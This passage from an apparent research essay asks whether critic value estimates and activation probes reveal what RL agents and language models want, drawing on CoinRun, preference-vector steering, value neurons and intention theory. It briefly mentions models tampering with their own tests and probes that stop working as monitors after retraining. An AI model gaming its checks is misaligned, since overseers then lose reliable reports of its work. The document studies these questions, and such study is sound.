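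The actor moves towards the end of the level, and the critic gives high estimates there. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. An agent seeking the states with the highest estimates would have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. Instead, the agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right through it every time.

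The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, though the coin was the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues attribute this difference to the two networks' different inductive biases, meaning the patterns each learns most readily. The networks' different tasks probably contributed too. In the training levels, an actor could do well by heading right and dodging obstacles. A critic couldn't predict the return from that rule alone. It needed some sign of how close the agent was to the coin, and the wall was a large and reliable one.

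The actor kept going right where the critic's estimates fell, even though its training had depended heavily on the critic. The agent's λ was 0.95, so for an action taken 100 steps before the end of an episode, the actual return had a weight of only about 0.6%. All the rewards before the coin were zero. Nearly everything the actor learned about its early moves, including to go right, must therefore have come from changes in the critic's estimates.

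The actor may also have responded to the coin when the critic didn't. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Anyone who relied on the critic would have concluded that the coin had no effect on the agent.

The experiment covers one game, and the actor and critic disagree at the wall, in states that neither network was trained on. Every training episode ended at the coin, so the critic had no data on what lay beyond the wall, and its low estimates there are extrapolation. On ordinary training levels, moving right raised the estimate and the actor moved right, so the critic's estimate may track what the agent pursues in familiar situations. But we can watch the agent directly in those situations, and the reason for reading its estimates was to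 learn what it would do in new ones.

More varied training reduces the problem, at least for the actor. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. Running the same 950-image test on those agents' critics would show whether their estimates had also started to respond to the coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows such mistakes. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the right goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 of the average return. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the minimax regret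 objective avoids this problem. Under this objective, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In their grid-world experiments, methods based on this objective were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

Their theorems are about policies, but much the same ambiguity applies to critics. If the coin is always beside the wall, a forecast based on the wall has the same squared error as one based on the coin. Nothing in training forces the actor and the critic to rely on the same feature.

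### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to pursue reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash, picking it up and putting it away. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was already having them when the reward came. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has a reason not to, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button, and less trash would get put away.

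Turner acknowledges that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but he argues that these proofs assume the agent tries everything, which no agent in the real world does. For example, a person who never takes cocaine doesn't receive the reward that would make them seek it out.

If Turner is right, a forecast of reward can be accurate without reflecting what the agent pursues. CoinRun fits his account well, and so does another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent had to collect keys to open chests but got a reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. But neither game tests the most ambitious part of Turner's argument, which is about capable agents that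 understand where their reward comes from. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent had any idea of a reward signal that it could choose to pursue or ignore.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn without a model of their environment. A reply in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that the argument can fail even for these methods. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and REINFORCE trains it until it always pulls the left one. If someone then switches the levers and stops the training, a simple network keeps pulling the left lever. But a network that has a memory, receives its past rewards as input and has trained through many such switches will pull the wrong lever perhaps five times and then change over, without any change to its weights. Although this network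 never had a critic, it behaves as if it were keeping track of which lever gives the reward.

That example weakens Turner's conclusion and also shows how the premise could hold in agents without critics. The memory network must carry something like an estimate of each lever's payoff in its internal activations, and this estimate determines the action. Researchers could test such a signal by altering it and checking whether the choice changes, but they would have to find it first, because training never labels it as a value.

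A comment on Turner's later post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* makes a different objection, that language models increasingly want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to their reward than to what people intended. The commenter's example is a model that tampers with the code that tests its work. If so, the gap between reward and goal may be smaller in these models than it was in CoinRun. That wouldn't show that a critic's estimate governs what they do, because a model trained with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, could learn the same behavior.

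### Are human preferences critic values?

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, comes close to defending the premise for people in *Human preferences as RL critic values*. He suggests that when people say they value something, "value" may mean nearly what it means in reinforcement learning, an estimate of discounted future reward. He points to the dopamine system, which behaves much like the error signal from a critic. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response moves from the food to the light. If food follows the light only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. Herd proposes that the same system evaluates abstract things like freedom, though he says there is no direct evidence for this, since most of the precise data come from animals making short, simple predictions.

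He suggests that if a critic governed an AI system's plans, engineers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the critic's value for whatever concepts were active. This could immediately change the behaviour of an agent that plans with its critic, but it would not change a finished PPO agent's behaviour until training resumed.

A commenter on Herd's post objects that heroin would excite their reward system enormously, yet they don't prefer it. The commenter argues that they have learned to avoid heroin and that this learning is stored in the actor, so someone who extracted only the reward circuitry from their brain would get their preferences wrong. Herd replies that people who refuse heroin are usually imagining what would follow, such as withdrawal and a ruined life, and that the critic assigns those outcomes a strongly negative value. He accepts that habits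 can run without the critic, but thinks that the critic trained them and therefore controls behavior, "minus generalization errors".

*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme close to Turner's views, explains the same refusal differently. People foresee that heroin would strengthen a desire for heroin to the detriment of everything else they care about, and their present values lead them to refuse it. Both explanations involve looking ahead, but they differ on whether a single reward-forecasting system scores the imagined future or many learned values each push for or against it. We'd expect people to refuse heroin on either account, so the example can't show which is right.

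Herd's reply works best for agents that imagine outcomes and use a critic to compare them, where he is right that the estimate governs the choice, much as it does in a chess program. For agents that act without looking ahead, he concedes a lot by making an exception for generalization errors. The CoinRun critic had trained the actor, and the actor's behaviour at the wall was a generalization error in all 114 cases. In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Herd also assumes that language models trained on feedback have a powerful critic, at least during training, but this is often false for open models since R1.

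Herd's evidence doesn't show that the size of the signal measures desire, even in animals. He notes that the dopamine response depends on recent experience. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a response only about 40% as large in one that has sometimes had ten. The first animal may not want its four pellets more than the second does.

### When the actor and critic share a network

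An actor and a critic can be two outputs of one network without sharing one set of goals, so the critic's estimate may not reveal what the actor is pursuing. Herd mentions sharing a network as an advantage because it gives the critic access to everything the system has learned to represent. Sharing also lets the critic influence the actor in another way, because training the critic changes the layers they share. The actor may then respond to a wall that would otherwise not have affected its actions, even if the critic's estimates cancel out of every average update.

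But the CoinRun agent's actor and critic also shared their image-processing layers. Each was a small network on top of them, and the two still disagreed at the wall. Shared layers can give both outputs information about the wall without making both treat it as the goal, because each output learns separately how to use that information. An actor and critic that shared everything except their last layer might have agreed more often. One agent can't settle that, but it shows that an actor and critic can share layers and still have different goals.

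## Value and preference signals found inside language models

Many open language models have no critic, so anyone who wants a value estimate from one has to fit a probe to its activations. Researchers train some probes to estimate the chance that the model's answer will be right, and others to estimate how much the model favours one task over the rest. Only the second kind bears directly on what the model wants.

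A model's 40% success rate on a competition maths problem doesn't show whether it would choose that problem over writing a poem. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks while it played different characters. As a mathematician, it ranked maths problems near the top and romantic comedy near the bottom, while as a slacker who hates effort, it ranked a true-or-false question about sharks near the top. Changing the character can therefore change how the model ranks the maths problem, though the problem is presumably about as hard as before.

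### A forecast of the right answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained forecasting probes in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. The model answers a question and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At every token, the probe takes one layer's activations and outputs a number. Temporal-difference training moves each number closer to the next one and the last number closer to the reward. The discount factor is 0.99999, so a right answer 1,000 tokens away still counts for 0.99. The output is therefore very nearly an estimate of the probability that the model will get the answer right.

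Xu and colleagues tested how many inputs the probe needs by ranking them by the size of their weights and deleting the lowest-ranked ones. They call each input a neuron, although it is one coordinate of the layer's activations and not a unit with a known function. The probe's forecast was about as good after they deleted 99% of the inputs, and they named the remaining 1% "value neurons".

They scored the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The early forecast is therefore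 modestly better than chance, and some of it may reflect obvious features of the question, such as its length. By the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

This signal is closer to confidence than to wanting. Every correct answer is worth 1, so the forecast can vary only with the chance of success, as with AlphaZero's value head. A trivial sum gets a high forecast and an olympiad problem gets a low one, regardless of which the model would prefer to work on.

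The forecast also doesn't indicate whether the model is trying to succeed. Suppose Xu and colleagues had given the reward of 1 for wrong answers instead. They could keep the probe's first layer, reverse the signs of its output weights and add a constant, so that the new probe's output was one minus the old output. It would fit almost exactly as well as the old one. Since the ranking of neurons uses only the first layer's weights, the same neurons would rank highest, and they would now be value neurons for failure, even though nothing inside the language model had changed.

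Many of these neurons can also be found before a model is trained with rewards for right answers. Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen-2.5-7B and on a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths. Their overlap figures imply that the two models share about 44% of their top 1% of neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A model can evidently carry information about whether it will succeed before that training has rewarded it for succeeding.

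Xu and colleagues also trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changes the model's chance of success, and named its main inputs "dopamine neurons". They estimated that chance separately by having the model repeatedly finish its answer from each paragraph break. They then used the second probe to guide a search in which the model wrote four candidate paragraphs and the program kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a candidate at random. The signal determines what comes next in this set-up only because the researchers built a search around it.

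### Removing the value neurons

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model relied on the neurons they had identified, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero. In layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to 37.0%. When they zeroed a random 1% instead, accuracy was 77.0%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy to 1.2%.

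The damage in layer 2 was much greater on reasoning than on factual recall:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, but they call the evidence preliminary. They haven't established that probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and removing those could do damage for other reasons. In layer 2, however, zeroing the coordinates identified by several existing measures of unusually large activation or weight did much less harm.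 They also say that an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

A more basic difficulty is that the experiment measures whether the model can still solve problems, so the neurons might be ones it needs for reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that removing neurons can impair some abilities and largely spare others even when the neurons were not selected for a link to reward. Removing neurons selected for language tasks reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. When neurons selected for physical reasoning were removed, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

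The neurons might not even be specific to reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by how much more they contribute to reasoning than to matched text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% on this ranking raised the model's loss per prediction on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance and less than 0.1 for random groups. The neurons that seemed special to reasoning were largely ones that mattered for everything, so a larger effect than random removal is weak evidence that neurons are specific to reasoning.

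This reading may be compatible with the intact factual recall, because recalling a fact takes few steps and solving a competition problem takes many. If the damage spoils 2% of steps, a one-step answer is unaffected 98% of the time and a 35-step answer only 49% of the time.

A better test would change the forecast without changing the reasoning. Researchers could push the value neurons towards "likely to succeed". If the model then checked its work less or stated more confidence, while its arithmetic stayed as good as before, the forecast itself would be affecting the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues name targeted steering of this kind as a natural next step.

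### Utilities fitted from choices

Gilg and colleagues began with the model's choices, using a method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Utility Engineering* (2025). The model receives two tasks and chooses one to complete. After many such choices, a statistical procedure assigns each task a number, called its utility, so that differences between utilities predict the choices as well as possible.

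The procedure assumes that a task's appeal varies at random from one comparison to the next around an average μ. If s is the typical size of this variation for a pair of tasks, the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose s is 1 and a model picks a poem over a table of data 84 times in 100. The poem's utility is then 1 higher than the table's. If the model also picks the table over a tax form 84 times in 100, the poem is 2 above the tax form, and the model should pick it about 98 times in 100. Thousands of tasks can be put on one scale in this way without anyone comparing every pair.

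The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, maths problems, requests for harmful help and prompts that set values against each other. Gilg and colleagues measured the utilities on Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at the end of the user's message by a weight and adds up the results. They call the list of weights the preference vector.

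On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When a whole topic was missing from the probe's training data, the correlations were still about 0.83 and 0.87.

### What the fitted numbers measure

These utilities measure how consistently the model chooses one task over another. A large gap between two tasks means that the model reliably picks one, which doesn't necessarily mean that it wants that task intensely.

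Someone might always take £10 over £9.99 and always take £10 over nothing. These choices are equally consistent, so they don't show that one gap is a penny and the other is £10. Someone else might have two excellent job offers and change their preference from day to day. The fitted gap between the jobs would be close to zero, though this person may want both badly and would be miserable to lose them.

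If an agent is known to choose by a softmax over its Q-values, the consistency of its choices reveals the size of the gap between those values relative to the temperature. Nobody has shown that a language model chooses between tasks in a similar way. Language models also have their own sampling temperature, set by whoever runs them. If a model gives one answer a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, the chance rises to 88% at 0.5 and the fitted gap nearly doubles, even though the model's weights and everything it computes before it picks a word are the same at both settings.

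The fit also doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardised each character's utilities before comparing characters. Without a zero, a task with a utility of 2 could be one the model likes or just the one it dislikes least. Correlations like 0.87 are unaffected, because shifting or stretching the utilities doesn't change them. They show that the probe tracks the tasks' relative positions, so it measures whatever those positions measure.

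The utilities support comparisons within one model, under one prompt and one sampling setting. If the poem has a much higher utility than the tax form, the model will very probably choose the poem. The utilities don't measure how much the model would give up for the poem or how hard it would work at it.

### Does the probe read the task or the preference?

A probe could predict the utilities without detecting a preference. Harmful requests sit near the bottom of the default assistant's ranking, so a probe that only recognised harmful topics would do fairly well. Gilg and colleagues tested how far the text alone could explain the predictions by fitting a second probe to the same utilities using a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers and makes no choices between tasks. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted the utilities better than this second probe did, and the gap was larger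 for topics left out of training.

In a stronger test, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the persona Gemma played. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and after each request they inserted a response that carried it out. They read the probe at the end of the response, first with Gemma as the usual assistant and then with a prompt that made it play Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty.

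| | Harmful minus harmless, usual assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The evil character's prompt moved the preference probe's gap by 5.67, enough to reverse it. It moved the text encoder's gap by 2.22, which wasn't enough. A prompt for a different character, an AI that believes it has an inner life, narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it.

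This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the topic, but the reversal was clean only on Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the request, and at both points on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also swapped when the prompt ordered the model to lie, even though the encoder has no wish to lie.

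Gilg and colleagues also tested smaller changes of preference in both models. When they added a line such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for the matching tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the interest showed the largest difference in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The tasks stayed the same, so a probe that only recognised topics should have given the same scores.

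### Moving the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other, a method called steering. When the vector's size was 6% of the activations' average size, the model chose the task where it was added about 99% of the time. When the signs were reversed, the model chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

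Gilg and colleagues chose 6% after looking at the results, so the exact end points are exploratory, though an effect this large hardly depends on that choice. Steering only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down could stop the model from choosing it at all, but steering one up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suspect this is because most harmless tasks are already near the top of the scale.

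The probe predicted utilities even better on Qwen than on Gemma, yet steering shifted Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but steering up to forty times more strongly had little additional effect. An accurate probe can therefore find a direction that barely changes the model's choices, at least with this steering method.

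The other result is that when Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations, 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same. They suggest that the model computes its choice along many directions, so removing this one has little effect. They also mention that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but that is hard to reconcile with the larger effect of deleting a random direction.

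Researchers can control Gemma's choices by steering strongly with the vector, but Gemma seems able to choose without it. A Q-learning agent, by contrast, would have no basis for choosing without its Q-values. The premise that the estimate governs behaviour therefore holds only partly for Gemma.

Steering may change a model's choices by changing how it understands a task rather than how much it cares about the outcome. If you convince a friend that a dull film is hilarious, she will pick it over the others without loving comedy any more than before. Adding the vector to the words of a task could likewise make an unpleasant task look pleasant. In Leela, contempt led to the sharp line by changing the forecast, while DrawScore led to it by changing the value of a draw. Steering a task's description could work in either way.

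Gilg and colleagues also looked for the point at which Gemma chooses between two tasks. They ran the model again with the tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed about 31% of choices, so the activations partly encoded which position to choose. A probe fitted at this point to prompts with two options could therefore detect a decision already made, which doesn't show how much more the chosen option is worth.

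### Good, true and pleasant

The preference vector also responds to truth. Gilg and colleagues fed the models simple factual claims, half of them true, and the probe scored the true ones higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. They treat this as evidence that the vector generalises, since a helpful assistant prefers saying true things to false ones.

It could also mean that the vector measures something broader than preference. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) report in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that a single dominant axis carries both how good a model judges something to be and whether it agrees that a claim is true. When they intervened on this axis, the model produced a rationale to fit the verdict, even at the expense of factual accuracy. Agreement and desire can differ, since a person can be certain that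 a flight is cancelled and wish it weren't. If the preference vector lies along such an axis, a high score might reflect agreement as easily as desire.

One result counts against reading the vector as a plain record of what is true. When a prompt made Gemma play a compulsive liar, the gap in scores between true and false statements reversed, from +1.9 to −1.84, even though the facts were the same and the model had shown that it could tell which statements were true. The score seems to follow what the current character would endorse saying, which fits Gilg and colleagues' reading fairly well, though a text encoder can produce a similar reversal. Comparing scores for true bad news and false good news could distinguish assent from preference without the liar prompt. Higher scores for the true bad news would suggest assent, while higher scores for the false good news would suggest something closer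 to preference.

The vector might instead track pleasantness. In the Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then computed a vector for each emotion by averaging its activations and subtracting the average over all the emotions.

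They then had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted the choices into chess-style Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first shift and about 15% after the second.

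These findings support the idea that something like an evaluation influences the choices of a current, widely used kind of model. Sofroniew and colleagues built the vectors behind these findings without using any choices. But the scores are even further from a measure of intensity than Gilg and colleagues' utilities. For each pair, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded only which answer the model rated as more likely, so a narrow preference counted as much as an overwhelming one, and an activity that narrowly beat all the others would rank first.

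The study also separates pleasantness from intensity. The emotion vectors differed most along an axis from fear to joy, which accounted for 26% of the variation. Another axis, running roughly from calm to excited, accounted for 15%. "Fulfilled" is pleasant but calm, while "outraged" is unpleasant and intense. A probe for how good an option seems could therefore miss how intense the associated emotion is. Emotional intensity also differs from strength of motivation, since people pursue some of their most important aims quite calmly.

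*Negative Before Positive* compared how open models process good and bad news on the same topics, and found that bad outcomes registered in early layers and good ones mainly in middle to late layers. A probe fitted at a single depth might therefore detect one better than the other.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, argues that even the functional comparison between Claude's representations and emotions is incomplete. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations change its output without this wider reorganisation. If that is right, a vector can influence Claude's choice between two activities and still lack much of what makes a frightened or hungry animal hard to distract.

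### Whose preferences the probe finds

Even a perfect reading of the preference vector would leave open whose preference it was. The evil character's utilities correlate with the usual assistant's at −0.15, yet a probe fitted to the assistant predicts the evil character's choices with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one. Across the seven characters Gilg and colleagues tested, a probe fitted to one always predicted another's utilities better than the similarity between their preferences would explain. The characters seem to share some of the machinery for forming preferences, even though they prefer different things.

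Steering along the vector amplified whatever the current character favoured. On open-ended questions, it raised the evil character's evil rating from 3.1 to 4.9, while the usual assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

Characters may no longer share a preference signal after further training. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than only prompting it to act as one. The assistant's probe then scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 at predicting the assistant's, so neither probe was useful for the other character. Someone monitoring the retrained model with the old probe would have learned almost nothing about its choices. Further training doesn't always have this effect, since a probe fitted to a smaller Llama model still worked on versions trained to be sarcastic or poetic.

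Emotion vectors have a similar problem within a single conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, which may be the user's. A high reading for "desperate" may reflect only the user's distress at an eviction notice. In scenarios where the user and Claude should feel differently, activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before Claude's reply. The vectors don't keep a lasting record of any one character's state, although the model can recover that state by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

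## How commitment to a goal differs from a high value estimate

A Q-learning agent's value estimate governs its next action, but the argument that the estimate measures how much the agent wants an outcome also needs the premise that what governs choice measures commitment. Suppose one mail robot stands beside a letter worth 4, which it will certainly collect on the next step, so its estimate is 4. Another is trying to reach a crate worth 30, but the lift it needs works only one day in twenty, so its estimate, ignoring delay, is 1.5. The second robot has gone to the lift every morning for a month, while the first might well do something else if someone moved the letter to the next room. The second robot seems more committed despite its lower estimate.

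The robot with the lower estimate looks more committed, but it may keep going back to the lift only because it has no better option. A fairer comparison would give both robots the same prospects and alternatives.

### Equal estimates, different persistence

Put two robots on the first square of the corridor, where the parcel ahead is worth 9 after discounting. On some days a package worth 12 also lies within reach of that square. A cautious robot reconsiders its plan at every step, which costs it 0.3 in all, and takes the package if there is one. A bold robot reconsiders only when its plan fails, so it goes straight past. If the package is there on a fraction q of days, the correct estimates before either robot has looked are:

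- bold robot: 9
- cautious robot: 12q + 9(1 − q) − 0.3 = 8.7 + 3q

When q is 0.1, both robots have an estimate of 9, but on a day with a package, the cautious robot abandons the parcel and the bold one carries on. When q is 0.5, the cautious robot's estimate is 10.2, which is higher than the bold robot's even though the cautious robot gives up its goal more easily. When q is 0.01, the cautious robot's estimate is 8.73, and the bold robot's is higher. The parcel is worth the same to both robots in all three cases.

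### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that beliefs and desires alone can't account for this kind of difference, and that intention is a separate state of mind. On his view, an intention is a partial plan that the agent has settled on and doesn't reopen without a reason. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) summarises the benefits of such plans. A creature with limited time to think can rely on earlier deliberation instead of starting from scratch each time, and other people can predict what it will do. Someone can want two incompatible things but can't sensibly intend both. Bratman accepted that agents sometimes change their minds, since plans go out of date.

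Computer scientists turned this into rules for artificial agents. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque described how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. A 1994 summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives the central definition. An agent has a persistent goal if it has the goal that something will become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will.

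Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent of this kind as fanatically committed. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They contrast it with an agent that may also drop its goal under other specified conditions. In their own formal system, intentions have the same standing as beliefs and goals, and no combination of beliefs and goals can replace them. They also define three policies for giving up. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops it if it comes to believe that it can't succeed, and an open-minded agent also drops it if it no longer has the desire.

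Here is how robots with these policies would behave at the junction, after deciding to fetch the parcel, compared with one that always takes the action with the highest Q:

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Highest Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of getting the parcel is now 5% | continues | continues | continues | takes the letter |
| The parcel is out of reach for good | continues | gives up | gives up | takes the letter |
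| It no longer has any use for parcels | continues | continues | gives up | takes the letter |

None of the three policies depends on how good the outcome is. A single-minded robot with a 5% chance of success keeps trying whether the parcel is worth 10 or 1,000.

An intention is also aimed at one outcome, while a value estimate adds up everything the agent expects. In Rao and Georgeff's example, someone intends to have a tooth filled and believes that pain is inevitable, but doesn't intend the pain. A critic would subtract the harm of the pain from the benefit of the filling and output only the total, which doesn't show which part of the visit the patient was pursuing.

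### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how much commitment is useful. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points for each hole it reaches before it disappears. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Planning took time, during which the grid could change.

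Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. The two robots in the corridor follow the same pattern: the cautious robot does better once q exceeds 0.1.

All the agents in these experiments had the same goal and the same scoring. They differed in how often they reconsidered, which an engineer could change without making any hole worth more. This is strong evidence that commitment can vary independently of worth, at least in agents that store their intentions explicitly. The experiments can't show whether a trained network contains anything that works like a stored intention.

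### Is persistence only a cost of switching?

Someone who doubts that intentions are anything special could reply that a good value maximiser also persists. The mail robot does so even though it stores no plan and compares its options afresh at every step. At the junction, the parcel's value exceeds the letter's by 4.1. On the first square of the corridor, going back for the letter is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the difference grows to 5.4, and on the second square it is 6.76. The toll needed to turn the robot round therefore increases as it moves along the corridor.

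Cheng and colleagues separated this kind of persistence from commitment in an experiment. Fifty students steered a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants, with instructions to use as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. On the tenth and last trial, the program deliberately pushed the character the opposite way as soon as a student moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. This left the chosen restaurant two steps further away than the other one.

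A value maximiser should now switch, and all 50 simulated ones did, but 35 of the 50 students kept going to the original restaurant. On earlier trials, random drifts sometimes left both restaurants equally far away. Students then stayed with their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, while the simulated agents split evenly. Students also persisted more if they had taken more steps before revealing a choice, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to longer deliberation.

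However, the simulated agents faced no penalty for switching. If changing one's mind carries a penalty equal to three extra steps, staying is the efficient choice, and a value maximiser would do the same as most of the students. A penalty that grew with deliberation could also explain the effect of timing.

Another of Cheng and colleagues' findings is harder to explain this way. At some crossroads, one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short one kept both restaurants within reach. People tended to avoid the path that kept their options open. A penalty for switching does not explain this, because someone can take the open path and never switch. A defender of value maximisation would have to add another penalty, perhaps for the effort of deciding again later or the risk of temptation. With enough added penalties the model will fit, but they will then play much of the role that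 Bratman gave to intentions.

A high value estimate doesn't show that an agent is committed to a goal. An agent with a switching penalty of 5 will stay with a goal worth 1 when a rival worth 5 comes along, while an agent without a penalty will drop a goal worth 1,000 for one worth 1,001. The first agent persists because of the penalty, which can't be inferred from its value estimate.

The objection supports a narrower claim. If a critic's estimates include the penalty for switching, the difference between its values for staying and switching shows how large a temptation the agent would resist in that state. But the estimates will change when the agent learns something new, and commitment includes what the agent does then.

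### Effort, wanting and vigour

Psychologists have separate reasons for distinguishing what an animal predicts from how hard it tries. According to Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory, people put in as much effort as a task demands, up to a maximum set by how much success matters to them. Someone who desperately wants a glass of water still uses little effort to lift it, because lifting it takes little. People stop trying if a task demands more than their maximum or looks impossible.

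The mail robot follows the same rule if we treat a toll as the effort that fetching the parcel requires:

| Toll for the corridor | What the robot pays | Value estimate at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0 (it takes the letter) | 4 |

As the toll rises from 1 to 4, the robot pays more while its value estimate falls. If the estimate measured drive, the robot would be trying hardest when the toll was lowest. A robot whose parcel was worth 1,000 would pay the same at the first three tolls, and its stronger motivation would show only if it kept paying at much higher ones.

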